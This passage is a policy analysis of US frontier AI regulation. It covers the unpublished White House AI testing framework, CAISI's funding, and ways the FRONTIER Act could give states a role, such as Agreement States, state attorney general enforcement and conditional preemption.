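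The administration completed its testing framework by an August 1 deadline, but the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The White House still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government that month, but in early November the administration declined to produce key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The framework reportedly leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. These include advanced Chinese models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

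Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a hacking test in full could help attackers. But states cannot sensibly leave a risk to the federal government without knowing whether it tests for that risk. Illinois, for example, cannot tell whether a federal standard meets its condition of independent audits without seeing the standard.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's evaluator, used to publish some of its findings, including a report on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in May. In June, after reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing, Senator Ted Budd (R-North Carolina) asked the White House to let it continue.

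CAISI is also small. Congress gave it $10 million of the $1.85 billion appropriated for its parent agency, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter from members of the U.S. House. IFP adds half of a two-year loan and puts CAISI's 2026 budget at about $15 million. It estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, so the whole budget would pay for at most 43 such employees and leave nothing for computing.

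IFP thinks CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to carry out its duties under the administration's own AI plan. Before Mythos appeared, the White House requested $27 million for 2027. According to FedScoop, Representative Obernolte has put the need at close to $100 million. Bullock notes that the June draft would have authorized that amount every year, but the FRONTIER Act that Obernolte introduced in July authorizes no funding.

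Congress could raise or cut the new regulator's budget each year, but section 9 would bar the states from acting until Congress repealed it. There are several ways to give states a role in case the federal regulator does too little.

### Agreement States

The Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC transfer some of its licensing work to states. The transfers cover radioactive isotopes, uranium and thorium, and limited quantities of the materials that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, as NRC's *Agreement State Program* explains. Hospitals, universities and factories use many of these materials. A state joins in five steps:

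1. The governor asks the NRC for an agreement and certifies that the state has an adequate program.
2. NRC staff check that the program protects the public and is compatible with federal rules.
3. The NRC publishes the proposed agreement for comment.
4. The governor and the NRC's chair sign it, and the state takes over the licenses.
5. The NRC reviews the state's program periodically and can take the authority back.

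Connecticut applied to become an Agreement State in October 2024 and signed its agreement with the NRC in September 2025 (NRC's *Notification of Agreement* (2025)). It became the 40th and took responsibility for 104 licenses, but the NRC kept control of the two operating reactors at the Millstone plant (Nuclear News' *Connecticut signs agreement with NRC for handling of nuclear material* (2025)). The state expects $1.7 million in license fees, which will help pay for staff (Connecticut House Democrats' *CT Becomes 40th U.S. NRC Agreement State*). Indiana has applied to become the 41st and would oversee nearly 200 users of radioactive materials (ExchangeMonitor's *Indiana sets out to become an NRC agreement state* (2026)).

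Congress could let California audit the AI developers based there against federal standards and charge them for the cost. California would gain a formal role, developers would still have one set of rules, and the Commerce Department would need fewer people. The FRONTIER Act has no such provision, so Congress would have to add one.

The nuclear program works partly because its licensees are numerous and local. A state inspector can drive to a hospital and check how it stores its isotopes, and an accident there would mostly affect people nearby. Frontier AI has only a few developers, concentrated in a few states, and their models could harm people anywhere. In this respect frontier AI is more like nuclear reactors, whose regulation the NRC has never handed over to the states.

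The Agreement State program also depends on a competent federal regulator to judge whether each state's program is good enough. An understaffed AI office might approve a poor program or never approve any. Agreement States also have to follow changes in federal policy. PolicyRisk's *Indiana to Assume Some NRC Nuclear Safety Duties* notes that these states will have to update their own rules once the NRC finishes the changes under Executive Order 14300.

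### State attorneys general

Congress can also write the rules itself and let states enforce them, as it did with nutrition labels. This helps most when federal officials no longer want to enforce the rules. In January 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued Capital One over the interest it paid on savings accounts, but dropped the case the next month under the new administration. New York's attorney general sued the bank over the same accounts in May.

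Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who opt in would receive incident reports and audit results. They could sue a developer that failed to publish a framework or violated the one it published. Because the statute itself imposes these duties, the attorneys general could enforce them even if the Under Secretary never wrote detailed requirements.

But federal officials could limit this power in several ways:

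- State attorneys general would opt in under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write. If the Under Secretary wrote none, a developer could argue that no state had opted in and that no state could sue.
- A state could not start a case while the US attorney general was suing the same developer over the same violations. If the state had sued first, a later federal suit would put its case on hold.
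- The hold would end if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits. A settlement might count as such a decision, so a lenient federal settlement could end the state's case too.
- Only the US attorney general could enforce an emergency order, and no state could make the Commerce Secretary issue one.

Congress could remove the first obstacle by letting states opt in by letter. It could also let a state continue its own suit when a federal suit ends in a settlement the state considers inadequate. Developers would object that fifty attorneys general, most of them elected, might interpret the same rule differently or sue for publicity. Sending all such cases to one federal court would reduce the differences in interpretation but not the suits brought for publicity.

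More fundamentally, states can enforce only duties that exist. If the federal rules did not require a safeguard, a state attorney general could not use them to demand it.

### Preemption with an end date or a starting condition

The Great American AI Act draft would have barred state laws on AI development for three years. An end date like this gives the regulator a reason to show results before Congress reconsiders. But the ban on state laws would last all three years even if the regulator did nothing.

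Congress also tends to extend temporary bars on state law. In 1998, it barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years while it studied the question. It repeatedly extended the bar and made it permanent in 2016. A temporary bar on state AI laws could also become permanent, because the companies it protected would lobby to keep it and the states would have no recent experience of regulating AI to cite in reply.

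The alternative is to make preemption begin only when federal rules take effect. Under railroad law, states may regulate a safety subject until the federal government covers it. Congress used a more elaborate version for chemicals in 2016. When the Environmental Protection Agency defines the scope of its risk evaluation for a high-priority chemical, states generally cannot adopt new restrictions on it. If the agency misses its deadline of about three years, the states can act again. A longer-lasting bar begins only when the agency finds that the chemical poses no unreasonable risk or issues a final rule on it.

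For AI, Congress could apply the same condition to each subject in section 9. California could enforce its framework requirement until the federal one took effect, and Illinois could enforce its audit requirement until federal audits began. Until the first very large developer had to hire a federally licensed verifier, states could require outside judgments of whether safeguards were good enough. If Congress cut the regulator's budget and the regulator never licensed a verifier, the states would keep that power. Developers that wanted a single national standard would then have a reason to ask Congress to fund the regulator properly.

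The main weakness is that a poor federal rule would displace state law as completely as a good one. An Under Secretary who opposed regulation could issue minimal framework requirements and still bar states from regulating the same subject. Congress could guard against this by writing the most important requirements into the statute, or by delaying preemption until the federal rules were at least as strict as existing state law. Delaying preemption would bring back the difficult comparisons between federal and state rules that a federal floor can require.

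A starting condition would also make the law less stable. If a court suspended a federal rule a year after it took effect, the state laws would come back into force, and developers would have to be ready to comply with them again. The states might also have trouble enforcing those laws, because by then they could have reassigned the people who knew how.
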